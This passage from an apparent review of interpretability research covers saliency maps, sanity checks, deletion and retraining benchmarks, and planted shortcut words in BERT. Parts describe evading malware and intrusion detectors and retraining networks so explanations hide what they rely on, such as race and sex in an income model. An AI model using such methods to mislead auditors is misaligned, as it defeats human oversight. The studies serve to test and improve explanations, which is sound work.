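In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) make a stronger case that superposition is a main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks, they found that more superposition made attacks more effective, and that training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. They also studied ResNet18, an image classifier, using sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a layer's activity into distinct patterns. In the network's last stage, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many patterns as ordinary images did, while FGSM examples activated only 1.02 times as many.

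The autoencoders also reconstructed the activity of robust models more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation could predict the same thing, because a robust model that ignores fragile patterns has fewer patterns to store. Separating the two explanations would require directly changing the amount of superposition in a real network, which Gorton and Lewis say they had no way to do.

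They suggest that superposition can even explain the accuracy on relabelled images, because the changes to those images contain interfering combinations of useful patterns. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it shows that superposition doesn't fully match either of the original explanations, because the patterns the network stores are real but their overlap is a side effect of compression.

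### Evidence from security data

In malware and network data, each column has its own meaning, so it is easier to ask whether the model uses a particular feature. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) reasoned that a detector that spreads its decision over many features should be hard to fool by adding a few. They trained five detectors, four of them linear, on two large collections of apps. For each malicious app, they measured how evenly the attribution scores were spread and how well the detector resisted an attack as it added more features.

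When each feature's score was its gradient times its value, apps whose scores were spread more evenly across features were generally harder to disguise. On the DREBIN apps, the correlation between evenness, by one measure, and difficulty ranged from 0.47 to 0.80 across the detectors. On the newer collection it was weaker for some detectors, with a low of 0.18. Integrated gradients gave similar results.

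The plain gradient did not reliably indicate which apps are harder to disguise. A linear detector has the same gradient for every app, so the gradient's evenness can't explain differences between apps. For the one nonlinear detector, the correlation by the same measure was 0.04 on DREBIN and −0.78 on the newer apps.

Like the attack of Grosse and colleagues, this one can only add features that the app lacks. Those features have the value 0, so their scores (gradient times value) are also 0, and they cannot be among the high-scoring features. The scores help predict how many features the attacker will need to add, but not which ones.

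*Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of fragile patterns to single columns of network data. It calls a column "non-robust" if the column is important to the model and attacks on it often succeed. It measures importance by the column's Shapley value for the model's predictive performance, which is close to measuring reliance. Removing the non-robust columns one by one made attacks less and less successful, until they barely worked. Models trained only on the non-robust columns were still highly accurate.

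Both results follow partly from the definition, since Zhang and colleagues chose columns that were important and easy to attack. But the accuracy shows that such columns can carry plenty of information about ordinary traffic. In their data, the total time between forward packets fell within one narrow range for all the malicious connections, while benign connections were spread across the full range of values. A model can learn a useful rule from this, and an attacker can evade it by changing the timing slightly.

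Their examples for botnet traffic also show how poorly ease of attack can match importance:

| Column | Importance | Success when an attack changes only this column |
|---|---|---|
| Number of PSH flags | 0.175 | 67% |
| Number of URG flags | 0.100 | 35% |
| Average packet length | 0.025 | 5% |
| Duration of the connection | 0.025 | 100% |
| Total time between forward packets | 0.0125 | 100% |
| Shortest idle time | 0.0125 | 100% |

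The three columns that always let the attack succeed are among the least important of the six. Zhang and colleagues picked these columns as illustrations, so the table doesn't show how common this mismatch is. It does show that an attack can succeed every time by exploiting a column the model uses on ordinary traffic, even when other columns matter much more to the model's performance.

### What a changed feature implies

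If an attack works by adding a real but fragile pattern, the model also uses that pattern on ordinary inputs. In that case, when the attack changes a table column such as the time between packets, there is good reason to suspect that the model relies on that column to some extent. When the attack changes a pixel, it shows only that the pixel is part of a pattern the model uses, and the model might do just as well without that pixel.

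If the attack exploits an accident, the change shows only how the model responds near that input, not which features it normally uses. Under superposition, the model may well use the changed feature, but for a different decision. For example, the four-class network needs e3 to recognise class 3, but an attacker changes e3 to switch the network's answer from class 1 to class 2.

Testing the adversarial example on separately trained models provides some evidence. If it fools them too, a pure accident is less likely, but the models could share either a useful pattern or the same interference. Failure to fool them doesn't prove an accident, because models that store the same patterns in different arrangements also have different interference. A more direct test for a single column of tabular data is to scramble its values and count how many ordinary predictions become wrong. Doing this for an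 image would require knowing what the pattern is, so that all of it could be scrambled.

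## Do the scores depend on what the classifier has learned?

If two classifiers give the same class probabilities for every input, a trustworthy score for a feature should be the same for both. The score should also change when random numbers replace a classifier's learned weights. Some common saliency scores don't meet these requirements. The gradient of a logit can differ between two classifiers with identical probabilities, and some popular modifications of the gradient hardly change when the weights are randomized.

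### Identical probabilities, different gradients

Suppose we add the same function g(x) to every logit of a classifier. This multiplies each term in the softmax formula by exp(g), which cancels:

exp(S_c + g) / Σ_k exp(S_k + g) = exp(g)·exp(S_c) / (exp(g)·Σ_k exp(S_k)) = P_c

The probabilities are unchanged at every input, but the gradient of each logit changes from ∇S_c to ∇S_c + ∇g, where ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to all the features. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that g is arbitrary, so the gradient of a single logit can be arbitrary too.

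For example, we can make the malware detector a two-class classifier by using f as the logit for class 1 and 0.5 as the logit for class 0. At x1 = 0.8 and x2 = x3 = 0.5, the gradient of the class 1 logit is (0.75, 0.4, 0.4). If we add 10·x3 to both logits, the gradient becomes (0.75, 0.4, 10.4), and internet access ranks far above the other two features. If we instead subtract f from both logits, the gradient is zero, so the saliency map is blank. Each app's probability of being malware is the same in all three versions.

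The version of JSMA that uses logits has the same problem. Suppose increasing a feature changes the target's logit at a rate of 2 and the logits of two other classes at a rate of −1 each. The feature scores 2 × |−1 − 1| = 4. If g rises at a rate of 1 with that feature, the three rates become 3, 0 and 0, and the score is 3 × 0 = 0. JSMA then ignores the feature, even though increasing it raises the target's probability exactly as much as before.

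This shift leaves the gradients of the probabilities unchanged because the probabilities themselves don't change. It also doesn't affect the gradient of the difference between two logits, since g cancels. But if "the same outputs" means only the same labels, two classifiers with the same outputs can have different probability gradients, because multiplying all the logits by 100 changes those gradients without changing any label.

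Srinivas and Fleuret also note that two networks can have almost the same loss at every input but very different loss gradients. Adding a small, fast wiggle to the loss, like the one in x + 0.01·sin(1000x), hardly changes the loss but can change its gradient greatly. They add that when a network is very confident, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, so a little noise left over from training can easily dominate the gradient.

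### Why do logit gradients look meaningful?

The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it gives a network no reason to prefer one g over another. Yet the logit gradients of ordinary networks often trace the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation is that the logits also contain an implicit model of the data. We can define a probability density over inputs and classes together as

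p(x, c) = exp(S_c(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Under this definition, the probability of class c given x is exactly the softmax probability. If the classes are equally common, ∇S_c is the gradient of log p(x | c), so it gives the direction in which x would most quickly become a more typical member of class c. Adding g to every logit makes some inputs more common and others rarer, but doesn't affect which class each input probably belongs to. The gradient of a logit therefore mixes what distinguishes one class from the others with what makes an input look like typical data of any class.

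Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that logit gradients look meaningful when this implicit model resembles the real distribution of the data. To test this, they trained four 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one with score matching, which fits a density using the gradient of the log density (the "score" here, not a saliency score). In practice, this penalises the network if the correct class's logit is steep at a real image or rises with added noise. They trained another to do the reverse, by rewarding logits that rise with noise, and a third with only a penalty on large gradients.

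They then started from random inputs, changed them step by step to raise one class's logit, and used an independent classifier to label the results.

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images labelled as the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Reverse of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

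The gradient maps followed roughly the same order. They were clearest for the networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty, and noisiest for the network trained in reverse. The clearer maps were also better at picking out pixels that could be replaced with the image's average value without lowering accuracy.

These results fit the hypothesis, but the maps may also have improved simply because the networks became smoother, whether or not they modelled the data better. Score matching already includes a penalty on large gradients, and that penalty did better by itself on the generated images. The standard network's implicit model also had at least one flaw, since it gave noisy images a higher density than real ones.

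Another test used the maps from all four networks to choose which pixels to replace in the standard network's input images. The maps from the two smoother networks worked better than the standard network's own gradients. This casts doubt on using such a test to judge explanations, because a map computed from a different network can't show what is specific to the standard one. It may do well just by marking where the object is.

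Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to explain classifiers. They also recommend that pixel-deletion tests measure the change in probability or accuracy rather than the change in a logit, which has the same problem as the logit's gradient.

### Networks altered to produce misleading maps

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, applied the shift to VGG19, a large image classifier. They set g to 10 times the total activity at the upper left position of the network's last pooling layer. They made maps with Grad-CAM, which weights each channel of a late layer by its average gradient and adds the channels up to show roughly which areas matter. In pictures of a soccer ball and a dog, the maps computed from logits moved to the upper left corner. The maps computed from probabilities didn't change, and neither did the network's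 outputs.

Lerma and Lucas show only a few pictures, but the outputs provably stay the same for every picture. They didn't have to retrain the network, and further training wouldn't remove the alteration, because the loss doesn't depend on g. They distinguish the altered VGG19 from a network that recognises horses by a watermark in the corner of the photographs. A map that highlighted the watermark would be correct for that network, whereas the altered VGG19 doesn't use the corner any more than it did before.

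Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, trained networks further on ImageNet with an extra loss term that rewarded misleading saliency maps. In one experiment, they pushed the high Grad-CAM scores to the edges of the image. By their criterion, this worked for 89.2% of 10,000 test images on VGG19, 97.3% on ResNet50 and 81.8% on DenseNet121. Accuracy fell by only 0.9, 1.9 and 0.7 percentage points.

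They also tried to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in images that contained both. The swap succeeded about 95% of the time on VGG19 when they targeted layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the units of each layer in turn, from last to first. It almost never succeeded on DenseNet121.

The new maps could be right if the altered networks had started to use different parts of the image. Heo and colleagues checked this on a DenseNet121 they had trained to hide its original top-scoring pixels from Grad-CAM. When they disturbed parts of each image in the order given by the original map, the output fell almost equally in the original and altered networks. When they followed the new map, the output fell less than with a random order. So the altered network still depended on much the same areas, but its new map highlighted others.

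Unlike Lerma and Lucas's alteration, this one slightly changes the function the network computes. The derivatives are still correct for the altered network, but that doesn't help someone looking for a hidden dependence. In another example from Heo and colleagues, an income classifier had high LRP scores for race and sex. Further training reduced both scores to about zero and left accuracy essentially unchanged. A regulator who saw only the altered classifier and its map would have no reason to suspect it.

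The extra training had an unpredictable effect on plain gradients computed at the last convolutional layer or block. When it targeted LRP, the gradient maps also moved to the frame for 67% to 88% of images, depending on the network. When it targeted Grad-CAM, the gradient maps moved for 92% of images on DenseNet121 and for none on VGG19 or ResNet50.

### Shifting the input

Some changes to a classifier only compensate for a change in how the data are recorded. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, test whether such a change affects the scores. A unit in a network's first layer computes w·x + b, where w is its weights and b a constant. If we add m to every input, we can replace b with b − w·m, and the unit's value stays the same:

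w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

The new network gives x + m the same output that the old one gave x. It also has the same weights, so the input gradient is the same.

Gradient times input, a common score that multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, can differ between two networks that treat every image identically. Kindermans and colleagues compared two such MNIST networks, one for pixels between 0 (black) and 1 (white) and one for the same pixels minus 1. Suppose a black background pixel and a white stroke pixel both have a derivative of 0.5. In the first network, the background pixel scores 0 and the stroke pixel scores 0.5. In the second, they score −0.5 and 0, so the nonzero score has moved from the digit to the background.

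The two maps differ because gradient times input estimates contributions relative to a baseline of zero, and zero means black in one network and white in the other. The maps therefore show different comparisons, and both could be accurate. But a user may not realise that choosing an encoding also sets the baseline.

Integrated gradients fails the test with a baseline of zero but passes with a black image, because black shifts along with the data. However, Kindermans and colleagues set every pixel of their "black" baseline to the lowest value in the data, so this version also fails when the shift varies from pixel to pixel, as in a checkerboard pattern. Adding the same checkerboard to the baseline would fix this. They also calculated a shift from a hand-drawn cat that made several methods show the cat as the explanation for a digit.

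The plain gradient passes this test because it doesn't use a baseline. Guided Backpropagation also passes. It is computed like the gradient, except that it discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. But a method can also pass without using the network at all. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, would produce the same map for both encodings, since subtracting 1 from every pixel doesn't move the edges.

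### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages. At each stage they compared the new map with the original, using rank correlation and measures of visual similarity. They also randomised each layer on its own, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on digits and pictures of clothing.

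| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes substantially |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The signs of the scores change, but the outline of the object remains |
| Guided Backpropagation | The map hardly changes |
| Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation) | The map hardly changes |

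In the third row, the result depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. For integrated gradients on Inception v3, the rank correlation with signs fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, as people often do when they display a map, the correlation stayed high and a bird was still visible after several stages. This happens because the method multiplies gradients by the input. On a handwritten digit, every black pixel scores 0 whatever the weights are, so the shape of the digit stays visible even when the gradient is pure noise.

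In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The gradient maps again changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten 0. The digit also remained visible with integrated gradients and gradient times input, so someone looking at these maps could easily believe that the network had learned to read digits.

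Networks with random weights can produce sensible-looking maps because of their architecture. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one random 3 × 3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The derivative for a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the derivatives there are equal, but at an edge both the pattern and the derivatives change. The gradient map therefore shows edges even though the network hasn't been trained. So even with plain gradients, a map that traces an object's outline is weak evidence that the network has learned to recognise the object.

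### Are the randomisation tests fair?

A saliency method may produce the same map for a trained network and a random one because both networks respond to the same part of the image. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, observe that this may happen with MNIST, where each image contains only a digit and both networks may respond mainly to it. They designed tasks in which the two networks should respond to different parts of the image. In one task, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from one group of classes. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for an untrained one.

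These experiments show that Guided Backpropagation's maps can depend on what a network has learned. But Yona and Greenfeld support this with example pictures instead of measurements, and their result doesn't show that the method works on ordinary photographs. If its map of a photograph is nearly the same before and after training, we can't learn much from it about what the training changed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise a more serious problem with these tests. A method that ignored the network and drew a new random map each time would get the best possible result, because its maps would have almost no similarity to each other. Gradients in deep ReLU networks can resemble noise, so noisiness may explain some of the gradient's good performance. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*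 (2021) suggests that random weights may also make a network less smooth, which would add more noise to its gradients.

Binder and colleagues also argue that an accurate map shouldn't change completely when only the top layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the top layers can't either, so the grass should score zero both before and after randomization. Areas that strongly activate the lower layers tend to keep their influence. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size. With random weights, the less active group makes the larger total contribution only about 6% of the time.

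Residual networks preserve even more information because their skip connections carry it around the randomised layers. In a ResNet-34, the logits after one layer was randomised were still clearly correlated with the original logits. A map that changed completely in that case would have changed more than the network did.

Another kind of test ranks the methods very differently. Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image and measured how far the network's output fell. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, even though Guided Backpropagation does worse than all three on the randomisation test. Blurred patches make an image unnatural, so this test is also imperfect. Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation should be used only to check whether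 a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. This hurt the gradient methods most and barely affected Guided Backpropagation. The largest gap between methods narrowed only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. Noise therefore explains some of the original differences, but apparently not most of them.

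Their other version drops the comparison between maps. It measures how much more complex a map becomes when all the weights are random:

(complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

Complexity here is the entropy of the scores, which is high when they are spread evenly over many values. This version ranked Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient. That may be because a noisy map is already complex and can't become much more so. If so, the new test penalises noise, which the old one rewarded. Completely random maps didn't always come last. Hedström and colleagues measured the reliability of the original test and both revisions on a scale from 0 to 1, and the results ranged from 0.52 to 0.74.

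Randomising the weights changed the maps from all the methods they tested at least somewhat, including Guided Backpropagation, so all of them pass if the only requirement is that the map depends on the weights.

### Why passing is not enough

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the randomisation test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. This seems right if the randomisation changes how the network responds to the input, because a map that stays exactly the same after such a change can't be describing the response.

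But a map can change and still be a poor explanation. Suppose we scramble the malware detector by swapping x1 and x3, which gives x3(x1 + x2 − x1·x2). For an app with all three permissions, the gradient changes from (1,0,0) to (0,0,1), so the gradient passes the test. This shows that the gradient depends on the detector, but the test can't reveal that the original gradient misses the redundant pair x2 and x3.

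Grad-CAM also passes Adebayo and colleagues' tests, yet Heo and colleagues could alter a network so that Grad-CAM highlighted the frame of almost any picture. The randomisation test checks whether the map changes when the network's weights are randomised. Heo and colleagues' experiment shows that the map can also change when the network still works nearly as well and, in the case they checked, still depends on the same areas of the picture.

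Researchers still use the test and sometimes conclude too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), a paper about an image classifier designed to be interpretable, randomises the network's layers and finds that the new maps are not very similar to the originals. It takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". This result shows that the maps depend on the weights, but not that the classifier uses the highlighted regions.

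## Do high-scoring features carry the information the model uses?

One way to check whether a network uses the pixels that a saliency map highlights is to delete them and measure how far the accuracy falls. If the saliency scores are right, accuracy should fall further than it does after deleting the same number of random pixels.

However, deletion produces images unlike any in the training data. Accuracy may fall because the network has lost information it needs, or because it wasn't trained on images with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%,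 so most of the information was still in the pictures, but the original network couldn't use it.

Researchers still delete pixels without retraining the network. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) blacked out the highest-scoring 10% to 90% of pixels and tracked the class probabilities. They found the same trends with blur or noise, which is reassuring, but images with blurred or noisy patches also differ from those the network was trained on.

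### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has three steps:

1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, those with the highest scores, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and test it on the altered test images.

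If a ranking is good, removing the pixels it ranks highest should make the new network's accuracy fall sharply. This table shows accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels, averaged over five new networks. Food 101 contains photographs of dishes, and Birdsnap contains photographs of birds.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
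| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |

The gradient did worse than random at every share tested, from 10% to 90%, on all three datasets. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, also beat the gradient at 90%.

The gradient ranking in the table kept the signs of the derivatives, so a pixel with a large negative derivative counted as one of the least important, although the output is very sensitive to it. When Hooker and colleagues squared the derivatives, so that only their size mattered, the ranking did slightly better than random. Squaring gives a fairer comparison for the maps of Simonyan and colleagues, which ignore signs, but this is still a weak result for a method that has access to all the network's weights.

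Retraining fixes the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Hooker and colleagues tested this with 16 features, of which only four were informative, and ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the top-ranked features, so the worst possible ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all twelve uninformative features. But if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone, so testing only one share of removed pixels can be misleading.

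### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

ROAR is also biased against the gradient. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a new network can often fill in scattered holes, but it can't fill in a large solid one. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing half the pixels from photographs of birds, neither of which used the network to choose the pixels. Accuracy was 71.0% after removing random pixels and 28.2% after removing one random rectangle.

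They then blurred the saliency maps from several methods before choosing which pixels to remove. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD, a variant designed to be less biased. Even without blurring, differences in the maps' scatter accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy. Gradient maps tend to be grainy, so the shape of the holes left by the removed pixels probably explains part of their poor performance.

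The holes can also reveal the class. If a map outlines a bird perfectly, deleting the marked pixels leaves a hole shaped like a bird, and the new network can learn to recognise the hole. An excellent map could then get a poor ROAR result. Song and colleagues cite earlier work that found this kind of leak.

### Comparing the top pixels with the bottom ones

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind gradient saliency more directly. If pixels with larger derivatives matter more, a new network should learn more from them than from the pixels with the smallest derivatives. Their measure is

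DiffROAR(k) = (accuracy with only the top k% of pixels) − (accuracy with only the bottom k%)

To compute the measure, researchers rank the pixels in each image by the size of the derivative of the predicted class's logit with respect to each pixel. They make one dataset that keeps the top k% of pixels and another that keeps the bottom k%, setting the rest to zero in both. Then they train a new network of the same design on each dataset and subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's. A random ranking would give 0 on average, and a negative value means that the low-scoring pixels were more useful.

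They applied this to standard and robust networks on four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, Fashion MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and ImageNet-10 contains 80,000 ImageNet photographs sorted into ten broad groups.

| Data | Network | DiffROAR, standard model | DiffROAR, robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Fully connected, two hidden layers | Positive | Positive and much larger |
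| Fashion MNIST | Fully connected, two hidden layers | Close to that of a random ranking for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |

The negative values are the most surprising result. They mean that when only a small share of each CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-10 image was kept, the pixels that the standard network's gradient ranked last were more useful for classification than those it ranked first. This reversal doesn't occur in every network. With 20% of the pixels kept on CIFAR-10, DiffROAR was about −5 percentage points for a DenseNet-121 but slightly positive, at 1 to 2 points, for two other designs. Robust versions of all three reached roughly 15 points, and training against larger attacks raised the values further.

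The results hardly changed when Shah and colleagues used the gradient of the loss, filled the removed pixels with noise, or retrained with different settings. But on CIFAR-10, when they kept less than half the pixels, ranking them by the derivative times the sign of the pixel's value worked better for a standard ResNet-18 than ranking them by the derivative's size. So ignoring signs may not always be best.

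### A new network is not the old one

Both ROAR and DiffROAR measure what a new network can learn from the selected pixels. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is evidence about the original network only if the two networks learn the same features.

Suppose a network diagnoses a lung disease entirely from a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray, and its saliency map correctly marks the tag. If we delete the tag and retrain, the new network may learn to examine the lungs, and its accuracy may barely fall. ROAR would then count the correct map as a failure. Deleting the lungs wouldn't lower the accuracy much either, because the tag would still be there, so ROAR couldn't distinguish the correct map from one that wrongly marked the lungs. DiffROAR would do better if it left only the tag in the image, but it still couldn't show which of two informative areas the original network had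 used.

Shah and colleagues also tested the original networks without retraining them. The standard ResNets again failed and the robust ones passed, but the standard fully connected networks now passed too, including the one for Fashion MNIST that had done no better than a random ranking after retraining. It is hard to say which result to believe, because the test with retraining uses a different network, and the test without it uses images unlike those the network was trained on.

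### Feature leakage

To avoid this problem, Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the information was. Each image consists of two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square crossed by lines, which is the same for both classes. The order of the blocks is random.

Each test image had one block containing a digit and another containing a square. Standard networks labelled 99.99% of the images correctly, and blanking out the block with the square left almost all their predictions unchanged, so they clearly used the digit. Yet their gradients highlighted both blocks, and the gradient maps showed digit-like shapes where the image had only a square. The gradients of robust networks highlighted only the digit.

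Shah and colleagues suspected feature leakage, meaning that the gradient also highlights features that are informative only in other inputs. Here, those features are the places where other images have the digit. To test this, they made a second dataset with the digit always on top. The gradients of standard networks then highlighted the digit and not the square. The square was as uninformative as before, so its lack of information can't explain why gradients highlighted it in the first dataset. A network trained on this second dataset was right only about 55% of the time when the digit was moved to the bottom, so it had learned to use only the top of the image.

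A simplified version shows how leakage arises. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 or −1 and gives the label, while the other nine are 0. The function

S = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5

labels every input correctly according to its sign. Its gradient is 1 for each of the first five features and 0 for the rest, whatever the input. If x3 is the feature that equals 1, the gradient still gives x1, x2, x4 and x5 the same score as x3.

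Shah and colleagues prove that a neural network can behave this way too. Their theorem covers inputs made of d blocks, with the signal in one of the first d/2 and a little noise in all of them, and networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer. If training converges, it leads to a max-margin classifier, which makes its least clear-cut correct decision as clear as possible. They prove that at least one max-margin classifier has a gradient of the same size on every block that could hold the signal and zero on the others. They don't prove that every such classifier has this property or that training must find one that does. But when they trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on the ten-number inputs, its gradient gave equal weight to all five features.

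These gradients measure sensitivity correctly, since S would rise just as fast if x1 rose slightly from 0 as it would if x3 rose by the same amount. They also match reliance in this example, because scrambling any of the first five features across the population would cause errors and scrambling any of the last five would not. But they don't show what determined the label of this particular input, which is what people usually use a saliency map to find out. Multiplying each derivative by the feature's value would show it here, since four of the five products are 0. On BlockMNIST images, though, integrated gradients and four other attribution methods also marked both blocks.

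An attacker doesn't need to know which block determined the original label. Drawing faint strokes of a 1 over the square might change the network's label from 0 to 1. The changed pixels would then be in the only part of the image that the network didn't need for the original label.

### Features that help without being informative

Deletion tests also assume that a feature the model relies on must carry information about the label. In fact, a model can rely on a feature that says nothing about the label by itself. Statisticians call this a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain it with an example from a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues:

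x1 = z + noise

x2 = noise

The feature x1 is the label z, which is 1 or −1, plus noise, and x2 is just that noise. x2 alone doesn't help predict z. But x1 − x2 equals z exactly, so a model with weights of 1 and −1 uses x2 to cancel the noise in x1 and is always right.

If the noise has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the usual measures come out as follows.

| Measure | x1 | x2 |
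|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 1 | −1 |
| Accuracy of a new model that sees only this feature | 84% | 50% |
| Accuracy of the original model after scrambling this feature | 50% | 76% |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

The model relies on x2 by the definition used so far, because scrambling x2 lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 76%. A new model trained without x2 would do better, at 84%, because it would never have learned to subtract x2.

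Suppose we record x2 in units twice as large, so that its weight becomes −2 and the gradient ranks it first. Accuracy is 50% when we keep only the top half of the features (x2) and 84% when we keep only the bottom half (x1), so DiffROAR is −34 points. We can correctly infer from the negative value that x1 matters more, but not that the model ignores x2. Some pixels in the CIFAR-10 experiment could be like x2. For instance, a network might use the brightness of the background to correct for the lighting on an object, even though those background pixels would be nearly useless without the object.

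Wilming and colleagues propose instead that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. By that standard, the gradient, scrambling and deletion all wrongly score x2 as important. They derive this for a more general version in which the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. The best classifier still gives x2 a nonzero weight whenever there is any correlation. Haufe and colleagues' alternative, the covariance between each feature and the model's output, gives x2 a score of 0.

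The covariance is the better measure for finding which features are related to a disease, but it is the wrong one for predicting what would happen if the sensor for x2 broke. It can also be high for a feature the model ignores. If we added a third feature equal to z with a weight of 0, its covariance with the output would be 1, although changing it would never affect a prediction.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that counterfactual explanations may also include suppressors, and that changing a suppressor changes the model's output but not the real outcome. It is unclear how common suppressors are in practice. A wide range of attribution methods gave them credit in the simulations in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), but according to the paper, the size of the effect is hard to estimate and may vary a good deal between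 fields.

### Planting words in a text

Another way to test saliency scores is to teach a model a rule on purpose and check whether the scores reveal it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive or a comment is toxic. They inserted invented words into copies of some texts and let those words alone determine the label, using three kinds of rule:

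- A single invented word determines the label.
- An invented word determines the label only if another invented word is also present.
- The order of two invented words determines the label.

The altered copies made each dataset 20% larger. On test texts that all contained the planted words, models trained with these copies were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained only on the original texts were right 50% of the time. The models trained with the copies must therefore have used the planted words. This is a stronger guarantee than retraining can give, because it applies to the same model that the saliency scores describe.

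They tested BERT, a language model from 2018, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. The gradient for a word is a vector with one entry for each number in the word's embedding, and they used the vector's norm (its length) as the word's score. The table shows the share of top-scoring words that were planted, counting the top word for the first rule and the top two for the others. Each range covers three datasets.

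| Rule | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.99 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Two words together | 0.87–0.99 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Order of two words | 0.96–1.00 | 0.51–0.56 |

For BERT, the plain gradient found the planted words almost perfectly and did better than the more elaborate methods tested. This is probably the best result for gradient saliency in any of these tests. For the LSTM, it usually found only one word of a pair. On the toxic comments with the second rule, a reader would have needed to check the top 26 words, on average, to find both. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, which fits Balduzzi and colleagues' analysis of shattered gradients.

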